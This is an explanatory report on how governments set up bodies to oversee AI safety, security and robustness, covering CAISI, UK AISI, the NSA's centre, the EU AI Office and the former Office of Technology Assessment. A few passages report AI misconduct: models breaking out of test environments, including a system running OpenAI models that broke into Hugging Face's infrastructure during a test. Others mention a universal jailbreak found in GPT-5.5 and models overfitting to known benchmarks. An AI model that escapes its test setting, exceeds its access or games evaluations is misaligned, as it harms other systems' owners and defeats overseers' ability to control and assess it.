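# How governments organise oversight of AI safety, security and robustness

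## What government bodies for AI oversight do

Government bodies for AI oversight are public institutions that study artificial intelligence (AI), test it, advise ministers and military commanders about it, or set rules for it. Some oversee the AI that the state uses in weapons, intelligence work or benefits offices, while others oversee the systems that companies build and sell. Most take one of three forms: a dedicated centre with its own technical staff, an advisory board or steering committee, or a regular conference.

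The mandates of these bodies repeatedly mention safety, security and robustness. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, an outside panel that advises the US Department of Defense, used the three terms together in its *AI Principles* when it called for several institutions, including a steering committee, a university research project and an annual conference. It justified the conference by the "rapidly evolving nature" of AI. The board did not define the three terms precisely, and the glossary in the supporting document has no entry for any of them.

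### Safety, security and robustness

Safety means that an AI system does not cause unintended harm when people use it as intended or in other foreseeable ways. Security means that the system withstands deliberate attack, theft or tampering. Robustness means that the system keeps working when its inputs or surroundings differ from those its makers designed and tested it for.

Official US definitions are close to these. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards body of the US Commerce Department, takes its definitions of safety and robustness from an international technical specification. According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment, and a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST's security concerns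 include adversarial examples (inputs altered to make the system err), data poisoning (corrupting the data a system learns from) and the theft of models. Examples distinguish the terms better than these definitions do, because safety and robustness overlap: NIST also expects a robust system to limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting.

Take target recognition. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that uses AI to find military objects in images and other data. York (2024), in *NYT*, an article for the Kyiv Independent, relayed figures from Bloomberg: soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but in snow Maven's figure fell to 30%. The distance between 84 and 60 is ordinary inaccuracy. The drop from 60 to 30 is a failure of robustness, since nobody attacked the system and only the weather changed. (These numbers are history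 by now. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that Maven's main software platform has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024.)

Now suppose the weather is clear, but a tank crew has painted a pattern on the turret that makes the software label the tank a truck. The score drops as it did in snow, but this is a failure of security, because an adversary caused the drop and will look for a new pattern once engineers have dealt with the first. A failure of safety can occur even when the recognition works perfectly. Suppose one side's automated systems react to the other side's at machine speed, and the fighting escalates before any human can stop it. Every component meets its specification, but the outcome is still harm that nobody intended. The Defense Innovation Board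 worried about such escalation, and pointed to the "circuit breakers" that stop trading on stock exchanges when prices hit a preset limit.

The Board also cites a civilian case, a recruitment model that Amazon tried out and then dropped. Amazon had trained it on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and it favoured men. The harm came from the model reproducing its data faithfully; nobody had tampered with it, and the applicants were much like those in the data. It would have been a security problem if an applicant had hidden text in a CV to raise the score, and a robustness problem if the scores had become erratic after the company moved the model to a country where CVs follow a different layout.

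The distinction matters to anyone setting up an oversight body because the three problems need very different remedies. Fixing the failure in snow requires winter images and a new round of tests. Dealing with the painted turret requires staff who can think like an attacker. Preventing escalation may require no technical repair, only a limit on how commanders use the system or a decision not to use it. A body set up to deal with one of these problems may lack both the staff and the authority to deal with the other two.

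Governments now also use "security" to mean protecting the country from the misuse of AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and in June NIST (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In this second sense, a model can be a security problem even when it works correctly and nobody is attacking it, for example when a chatbot gives a poisoner a correct recipe. The same case can also count as a safety problem if the misuse was foreseeable. Because mandates written since 2025 may use either sense of "security", readers need to check which one the drafters meant.

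American names have since changed again. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though the legal definition is unchanged for now (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

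### The government's own AI and the companies' AI

Oversight has two different objects. One is the AI that a government itself uses. Here the government is owner or customer, so it can demand documentation, run trials on its own test ranges and refuse to put a system into service. Having that authority does not mean that anyone exercises it. The Defense Innovation Board recalls a tool with which the state of Idaho allocated benefits to adults with developmental disabilities. The state had not shown recipients the formula, and the tool had flawed data and statistical errors. It took a judge, in 2016, to find that the programme deprived people of their property rights arbitrarily. (The Board adds that the tool may have been a plain formula and not AI; the weakness in oversight would be the same.)

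Government bodies also oversee the AI that companies build and sell, above all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments do not own these systems, and their inspectors see only what a law or an agreement lets them see. CAISI works by agreement. NIST's description of the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly those related to cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons.

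Many governments divide oversight of military and civilian AI between a defence ministry and a civilian department. This division is getting harder to maintain. According to CSIS, Maven Smart System, the software platform that came out of Project Maven, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Its language functions have run on Claude, a commercial model from Anthropic, which reaches the platform through Palantir's software. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded contract terms that would allow "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", which requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from the products they use in their Pentagon work.

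A military tester who has approved a platform must reassess it whenever its underlying model changes, which may happen because of a contract dispute. A civilian centre that has tested the same model in a laboratory knows little about how the model behaves inside a targeting workflow. Neither body can assume that the other has filled the gaps in its own testing.

### Four functions

The daily work of these bodies falls into four functions: research and standards, testing, advice, and rules with enforcement.

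Research and standards work supplies the methods and definitions that everyone else needs. NIST, for example, has defined safety and robustness and drafted guidance on measuring "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do. It is taking public comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. Such standards are voluntary unless another authority makes them binding.

Testing applies such methods to a particular system. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. The questions concern procedures that can be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, the best of which answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered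 it in most cases, and their willingness to answer did not match the balance of risk and benefit. Such a result does not oblige anyone to act. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government has to analyse the findings and make the policy decisions.

Advisory bodies give findings and judgement to people who can act on them, but they cannot require those people to act. The Defense Innovation Board's members wrote in their report that the Department of Defense alone would determine what to do with their recommendations.

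Most AI bodies lack the fourth function, rules with enforcement. In car safety, by contrast, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses and publishes the data, and then prescribes national standards. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), contrasts this with AI, where companies share details with the government voluntarily. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them. The White House had also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August without releasing it to the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). NIST's list of CAISI's tasks includes no power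 to block or recall a model.

Governments can compel AI companies even where the bodies that test AI models lack enforcement powers. In those cases, compulsion tends to come from officials who hold powers created for other purposes, and who may or may not have read the test results. The "Supply Chain Risk" label, for example, had real force, but it arose from a contract dispute, not from an oversight body's test of Claude.

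### Three forms

A dedicated centre is a standing government unit with its own technical staff that studies or tests AI. CAISI and the UK AISI are the best-known examples. An advisory board is a group, usually of outsiders, that makes recommendations but not decisions. A steering committee is similar, but its members are serving senior officials who coordinate policy across their department. A recurring conference brings together people from government, companies, universities and the armed forces, but some other institution has to do any work between meetings.

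| Form | Research and standards | Testing | Advice | Rules with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated centre | Yes | Yes, if it has access to the systems | Yes | Only where a law grants the power |
| Advisory board | Can review or propose studies | No | Yes, its main task | No |
| Steering committee | Can set priorities | Can order tests, not run them | Yes, to the minister | Only inside its own department |
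| Recurring conference | Can spread results and prepare agreement on standards | No | Weakly, through public statements | No |

Only the centre can do hands-on testing, but it is also the slowest and most expensive form to build. A steering committee has some power to compel, but that power comes entirely from the official it reports to and does not extend beyond the department. These limits help explain why the Defense Innovation Board proposed a committee, a research project and a conference together, since each would have done work that the others could not.

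### The pacing problem and capture

Oversight bodies of every form face the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules and institutions that oversee it. NIST published its framework for managing AI risk in 2023 and was still revising it in 2026, by which time companies were selling many models as agents that act on a user's behalf. Rapid adoption adds to the difficulty. Palantir claims that the number of Maven Smart System users has doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, the number of users would quadruple between a board's annual meetings.

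Tests also become less informative over time. Models "overfit" to widely circulated tests, as Fenkell told FedScoop, meaning that they learn to do well on the known questions without a matching gain in the underlying ability. Scale kept DualChem's questions out of circulation for this reason. A testing body has to keep writing new tests to measure models as well as it did the year before.

An oversight body is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because a body that depends on companies for access to models, expert staff or its reputation has reasons to avoid offending them. It can also happen inside a defence ministry, where the overseer may depend on the programme office whose system it assesses.

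The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by companies or by outside assessors they select. The concern is sound, but "entirely" goes too far, since CAISI assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in 2026. CAISI's remit creates a similar tension, because its staff must both examine companies' models and defend those companies' interests. NIST describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact in the US government and expects it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

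That creates a risk of capture but does not prove that capture has happened. Nor do the centre's present troubles. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that findings could now be softened in deference to the industry. Others expect the arrangement to bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Political control and company control are separate dangers, though one can lead to the other.

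Keeping up with AI also conflicts with avoiding capture. The quickest way for an oversight body to keep up is to work closely with AI companies, hire from them and borrow their tools, but each of these steps makes capture more likely. Much of the design of an oversight body therefore involves deciding how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other.

Anyone who sets up such a body faces that choice repeatedly, in a fairly natural order. They first decide whether a new body is needed at all, and then where in government to put it. Next they decide how it will get access to models, and the staff and money to use that access. A defence ministry must also decide how to check its own AI. They then decide on arrangements for outside advice, a conference and work with other governments. Finally, they decide what happens to the findings and how anyone will know whether the body is keeping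 up.

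## Deciding whether a new body is needed

The case for a new oversight body usually starts from the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than law. Marchant (2011) gave the standard statement of it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, writing that emerging technologies develop at an accelerating pace while the legal machinery that might oversee them is, if anything, slowing down. He argued that this leaves some problems under increasingly outdated rules and others without meaningful oversight.

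In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why governments find it hard to control a technology even if they start early. While a technology is young, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's main answer was to make decisions that people could correct later, rather than to forecast better. This meant keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that tolerate error and not letting any one technology become entrenched. By that standard, a government that is unsure about AI should begin with an arrangement that lets it learn quickly and that it can easily change.

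*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that looks back over about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, concludes that the dilemma is real but not disabling. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before regulators began to clean them up, but the regulators did catch up. They did well where they already understood how the harm came about, as with air pollution, and where a limited number of competent operators could build precautions into equipment and training, as with nuclear power and civil aviation. They struggled with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and with technologies whose capabilities are broad and poorly defined.

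General-purpose AI has all three unfavourable features and one favourable one, which is that only a few companies build frontier models. According to the article, catching up late counts as success only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible.

### The argument and the objections to it

The argument for a standing body runs as follows:

1. AI changes faster than legislation.
2. The knowledge needed to oversee AI sits mostly in companies.
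3. Standing technical staff can acquire that knowledge faster than legislators or generalist officials can.
4. A standing body therefore narrows the gap.

**There is strong evidence that AI changes faster than legislation.** Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, says new frontier AI ships every six months (Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). California has one of the quicker legislatures. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed two AI auditing bills in September 2026. One of these gives the state until January 2029 to open a register of auditors (Xinhua (2026), in *California enacts new AI auditing laws*). At the pace Taylor describes, four or five generations of models will come out before then. In Washington, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing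 to regulate but no quick path to a law.

A new body will also lag behind AI development, though it can lag less than a legislature. Taylor compares today's evaluations to testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line, when it is too late to learn which step went wrong. The executive order that gave his own team its mandate addressed models far weaker than today's. But a new body's staff can replace an outdated test without waiting for a vote, provided that the founding law does not prescribe the test.

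The same proviso answers much of the worry that a new body will lock in today's understanding of the risk. Newsom objected to the 2024 bill because it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. A body with such a threshold in its statute would have to keep applying it even after it stopped making sense. But even an entrenched institution can change direction. After the Berlin Wall fell, some in Congress argued that the CIA had lost its purpose. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) describes how a congressional commission proposed turning the intelligence agencies towards emerging threats such as international terrorism. That proposal came from outside the agencies, which is a reason for any new mandate to set a date for an external review.

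**Companies largely hold the knowledge needed for oversight.** In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Berkeley law professor Gadinis describes how much companies already oversee themselves. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. Gadinis concludes that governments should build on these procedures by having independent auditors check them against a written standard, rather than create an agency.

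But the companies do not know everything about their own systems. During a cyber test in the summer of 2026, a system running OpenAI's models broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Taylor writes that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in, and that OpenAI realised only five days later that its own test was the cause. Gadinis himself reports that the UK AISI, testing GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the model's safeguards. Outside testers can therefore find things that the developer does not know.

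A body that needs the companies' knowledge is exposed to capture by them, and in the United States it is now exposed to political control as well. According to Gadinis, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who wants an AI regulatory commission, thinks Congress probably cannot make it independent (*The AI Regulatory Commission*, 2026). A president could publicly promise not to dismiss its members without cause, but nobody could enforce the promise.

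The risk of capture is a serious objection to a powerful regulator, because a captured licensing office gives false assurance to everyone who relies on its licences. It is a weaker argument against creating a new body, because the alternatives are also exposed to capture. Existing agencies answer to the same president, and private auditors depend on their clients.

Standing technical staff plausibly learn faster, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI, though small, is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. Taylor remembers the 2023 team as excellent too, but says it had neither the money nor the access to work alongside the companies' engineers. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser,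 told a House hearing that people who can test AI are hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. Technical staff give a body an advantage only if it can pay them and get them access to the models.

They also need not sit in a new body. The National Taxpayers Union, an American group that campaigns for lower taxes, points out that federal plans already spread AI evaluation over NIST, CAISI, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, and that this capacity is growing faster than the arrangements for governing it. Founders can check for duplication by listing the questions the new body would answer and finding out whether any existing agency has the staff, legal authority and intention to answer them. An agency that has only the authority may just need a larger budget.

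Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) take the opposite view in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. Programmers speak of "technical debt" when quick fixes pile up and make every further change harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that Washington has built up a similar debt by stretching laws written for other industries over new technologies, and they call for a new expert agency. They also want Congress to rework the older regulatory efforts. Without that reform, a new agency would be another quick fix on top of the existing laws.

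**A standing body therefore narrows the gap.** This conclusion can fail even if the first three steps hold, because someone still has to act on what the body learns. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested one frontier model days before it went offline, but its evaluations apparently had little influence on what happened. Leaders can set up a body like this, point to it when the public is worried, and carry on as before.

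Sunstein cites current risks and growing public concern as reasons for a commission. A body created only in response to public concern would deserve the criticism that it is merely symbolic. The commission he sketches would be more than that, because it could make rules, require disclosures, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders, and it might have to report on the dangers within 90 days of its creation. A more modest body can also avoid being merely symbolic if its founders name in advance the official who must respond to its findings and the decisions those findings could change.

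Giving an oversight body real powers invites the complaint that it will slow useful adoption. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, favours light-touch rules that deal with core concerns without sacrificing innovation. In its January 2026 AI strategy memo, the Pentagon likewise treated delay as the greater risk. The strength of the complaint depends on the body's powers. A centre that studies models need not delay a release, but an office that can block releases, which Gadinis says Senator John Thune wants, will sometimes delay them by design. Sunstein has not decided whether his commission should issue licences. Delay is easiest to justify for irreversible harms, because regulators cannot rely on acting later.

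### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

The US Congress ran a standing body of this kind, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), for more than two decades. In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had to take the executive branch's technical claims on faith. In the 1972 debate on creating the OTA, Representative Chuck Mosher said that they were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, judges that Congress created the office mainly because it wanted technical advice independent of the executive, and less because of the environmental worries that had prompted the idea. Some members already feared that it would duplicate the work of other agencies.

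The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* gives the fullest account of OTA, a research and advice body. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on the board that set its policy. Committee chairs and the board could request studies, and OTA's reports set out options without recommending any of them. The law barred OTA from operating laboratories or test facilities, so it could not have tested products itself.

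OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its annual funding rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. Congress capped its staff at 143 from 1985, although the reported figure reached 210 in 1993, perhaps because the count had started including contractors. OTA was small compared with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and had 3,250 employees in 2019, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

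Critics complained most often that OTA was slow. A full study could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that too many reports had come well after the decisions. Others complained of bias, above all in a study of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. The conservative Heritage Foundation accused OTA staff of setting out to discredit the programme, though it praised the office's quality controls in the same paper. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, replied much later that the technology clearly would not work as its backers claimed, and that OTA had said so.

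In 1995 a new Republican majority wanted to cut spending. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee on Congress's budget, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. A plan to shrink OTA and move it into the research service failed, and Congress voted $3.6 million to close the office. It left the founding law in force, so a future Congress would only need to appropriate money and appoint a board to reopen the office.

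People still disagree about why Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Republican leaders said they wanted to show their commitment to smaller government, as The Scientist's *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* reported at the time. io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science* quotes a later explanation from Newt Gingrich, who was Speaker of the House when OTA closed, that they kept finding scientists who thought OTA was wrong.

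Later events count against Packard's claim of duplication. GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, compared with OTA's 750 documents. OTA's total includes many short papers, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is very wide. In 2019, 24 years after Congress closed OTA, GAO opened a new science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140, almost exactly OTA's old limit.

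OTA's defenders conclude that Congress should rebuild it. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, and Tudor (2026), in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, both argue for this with AI in mind. In October 2026 a bipartisan group introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology, as announced in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). Earlier attempts have failed. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to restart OTA, but the final budget included no money for it. R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* finds lingering doubts among conservatives about whether the model worked, whether it suits Congress today, and its political baggage.

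The most useful lesson for anyone founding a new body is the title of the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). Critics said that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) answered mainly to its board, a very narrow constituency. An office like that has few defenders when someone proposes to cut it, and OTA's good reports did not save it. The accounts of its closure do not establish whether Congress legislated any worse without it.

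### When an alternative is better

A new standing body makes most sense when the same technical questions will recur with every generation of models and no existing agency has both the authority and the staff to answer them. Otherwise, one of five alternatives may work better.

**Adding staff to an existing agency** is the better choice when the agency already has the legal power and lacks only people. The new staff can use inspection rights, security clearances and working relationships that a new body would need years to acquire. In a study Congress commissioned in 2018 on its own need for scientific advice, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small advisory office. The study offers only limited support for this option, because it did not evaluate reviving the Office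 of Technology Assessment. The option fails where an agency's powers come from laws that do not fit AI, or where its main mission conflicts with criticising the technology.

**A commission with an end date** suits a government that does not yet know what powers it needs. Baird, a former senior counsellor at the Commerce Department, proposes a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months. It would work out the federal government's role, the duties of developers and deployers, how they should share information, and which international agreements are most urgent. Her precedent is a task force convened after the attacks of September 2001 by the Markle Foundation, which she then led. Within six months it produced a blueprint for sharing intelligence, which the official 9/11 Commission later included in its findings. But a commission cannot keep up with changing technology.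 With a new generation of models every six months, even its first report may describe models that have already been replaced. Baird wants embedded independent reviewers and a government safety review to start straight away, rather than wait for the commission.

**Federally funded research centres** are better when the work is mainly scientific and the government cannot hire the scientists itself. A House bill described by Cybersecurity Dive would have research centres evaluate AI models' capabilities and weaknesses, while GAO would audit how well companies protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. This sensibly separates new scientific work from ordinary auditing. The government still needs some technical staff of its own to decide what to ask the centres and judge how far to trust their answers.

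**Licensed private verifiers** work best when a clear standard already exists and someone can police the verifiers' independence. Three states moved towards this model in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Illinois now requires frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, California is setting up a system to approve verifiers, and Virginia is studying licences for them. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which sponsored the California bill, argues in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that verifiers keep pace with the technology "instead of freezing a single test into law". Fathom has an interest in the model because it had hoped to become a certifier under an earlier version of the bill.

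The weak point of outside investigations is their independence. METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face break-in with about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and it used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack (Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*). METR's findings may still be right, but the case shows how expensive an investigation can be and how easily the company under investigation can end up paying for it.

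Gadinis points to accounting as proof that private standards can become independent. More than 140 jurisdictions now require international accounting standards. But the profession founded the original standards body in 1973, and its successor became independent of the industry only in 2001, after pressure from the US securities regulator. That took 28 years, and AI companies would release dozens of generations of models in that time.

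Under **liability law**, courts make developers or users pay for the harm they cause. This avoids the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of predicting a new technology's harms, because courts act after harm has occurred. Liability can work better than a new body when injuries are limited and provable and the defendant can afford to pay, as with a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects applicants. It does little about disasters whose damages exceed any company's assets, or about military systems whose victims cannot bring a case to court.

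Liability can also clash with verification. The 2025 version of the California bill would have shielded developers of certified models from claims for personal injury and property damage, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The state's Chamber of Commerce and its consumer lawyers, who rarely agree, both opposed the bill. The law Newsom signed sets up a voluntary framework, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* mentions no shield among the law's provisions. With the shield, if a verifier had wrongly certified a model, anyone the model injured would have lost the right to sue its developer as well as the protection of a sound test.

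## Placing a dedicated centre in government

A government setting up a dedicated centre must choose its host and its legal basis. The host is the department or agency that employs the centre's staff, usually a standards agency, a science ministry, an intelligence or defence agency, or a regulator. It affects who will confide in the centre and who reads its findings first. The legal basis is a minister's decision, an executive order or a statute, and it affects how soon the centre can open, what it can demand and who can close it.

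Choosing the agency that will host the centre involves a trade-off. Companies speak most freely to an agency that cannot punish them, but such an agency cannot force unwilling companies to share information.

### A standards agency: CAISI

AI companies can easily trust NIST, which hosts CAISI, because it cannot fine them. NIST's May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently give the centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed. They would probably hesitate to give those models to an agency that could penalise them for the test results. The centre also started quickly because NIST already had laboratories, a payroll and a legal mandate to work on AI standards.

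The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. The order gave NIST a list of tasks, and the department set up the institute to carry them out. Journalists disagree about how and when the institute began, which is understandable because no statute describes it. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the order established it, and FedScoop dates it to late 2024.

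President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the institute stayed open. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI. The new name dropped "safety", and the mission changed too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift in federal policy from safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. CAISI took on the work of comparing American systems with those of rival countries and searching the rivals' products for backdoors (hidden ways into a system).

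NIST also expects the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Read strictly, that phrase excludes any danger that no model has yet shown. Escape from test environments was one such danger until models demonstrated it in the break-ins of summer 2026.

Much about the centre stayed the same. It remained in NIST, renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and continued testing. It also published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely, although Axios had reported that the centre was expected to turn from safety to speeding up AI. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the change as a new name for the same core mission. That is a fair description of the centre's testing, but less so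 of its purpose.

The second renaming, in autumn 2026, changed even less. The first tasks that SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, listed in 2025 reappear almost word for word on NIST's page for CAISSI, with "SI" in place of "AI". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old term. NIST's own page carries a "CAISI Assessment" below the new name.

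The main drawback of this host is that it keeps the centre far from decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. Transformer, citing Politico, lists seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded. Lutnick and the under secretary who runs export controls were among them, but nobody from CAISI was. The centre's director held technical meetings the following Monday.

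The Commerce Department later used an export control to force Anthropic to temporarily withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable. Anthropic objected that the action had no basis in technical facts, according to Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’*. The department thus had both the testers and the power to force a withdrawal, but in separate offices.

### A science ministry: UK AISI and the South Korean institute

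UK AISI began as a taskforce. Rishi Sunak's government announced it in April 2023 and chose an outside chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In November, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The process took about seven months and required no legislation.

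A science ministry offers speed, a research culture and a minister who can argue for the centre in cabinet. It has less classified information than an intelligence agency. UK AISI narrows this gap by working with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. But Britain's science ministry also has to attract AI companies to the country, so some of the centre's colleagues there do not welcome findings that embarrass those companies.

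Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on misuse with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute formed a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and it continued its safety research on whether people can keep control of advanced models.

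Gold finds that people in the field widely regard the British institute as a global leader in AI testing, although most frontier models come from American companies. A centre can evidently become good at testing without a statute, but it needs one to require access to a model when the developer refuses.

South Korea opened its institute before legislating for it. Its science ministry launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act allows the science minister to operate such an institute but does not require it, so the minister could presumably stop. Even so, the institute already had the legislature's endorsement when Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025, replacing a government of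 the rival party.

### A security agency: the NSA's AI Security Center

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. In September 2023 its director, General Paul Nakasone, announced an AI Security Center that would bring together the agency's scattered work on AI security. He could do this on his own authority because protecting sensitive government systems was already the agency's job. The centre dealt mainly with security in the older sense of protecting AI systems themselves.

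The centre's tasks have since grown. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the NSA, acting through the centre, to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. It gave the same instruction to the defence and energy secretaries and the director of national intelligence. The Congressional Research Service expects this work could include joint testing and technical support.

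A security agency already has staff with clearances, secure computers and current knowledge of how foreign governments attack, all of which a civilian host struggles to get. It is also a durable home, because a disagreement about AI is unlikely to lead a government to abolish an agency like the NSA. But a security agency classifies much of what it learns, so outsiders cannot check those findings. Foreign governments and many companies will also be slower to share information with a spy agency than with a standards institute.

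The NSA also has a conflict of interest that NIST lacks, because it breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones. A model that excels at finding software flaws is a danger the agency should report, but also a tool it may want to use.

### A regulator: the EU AI Office

The European Commission created the EU AI Office by a decision of January 2024 and put it in its directorate-general for digital policy. The AI Act, a regulation that binds all 27 member states, entered into force that August and gave the office most of its work, mainly supervising general-purpose models. Of the centres described here, only the AI Office has a host, the Commission, with the legal power to demand documents from a model's developer and fine developers who break the rules.

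The EU AI Act protects the AI Office's powers more than the office itself. It defines the office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. The European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to remove the powers, but the Commission could on its own rename, split or merge the unit that uses them.

Regulatory powers of this kind take a long time to establish. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models to a text that had not been designed for them. The final version let the Commission enforce those rules only from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Companies are also less candid with a regulator, because any flaw they disclose may be used as evidence against them.

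### Decision, order or statute

A ministerial decision is the quickest legal basis for a centre and suits one whose role is not yet settled, but the next minister can undo it just as quickly. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, for example, needed only an announcement to change the name and mission of the US AI Safety Institute.

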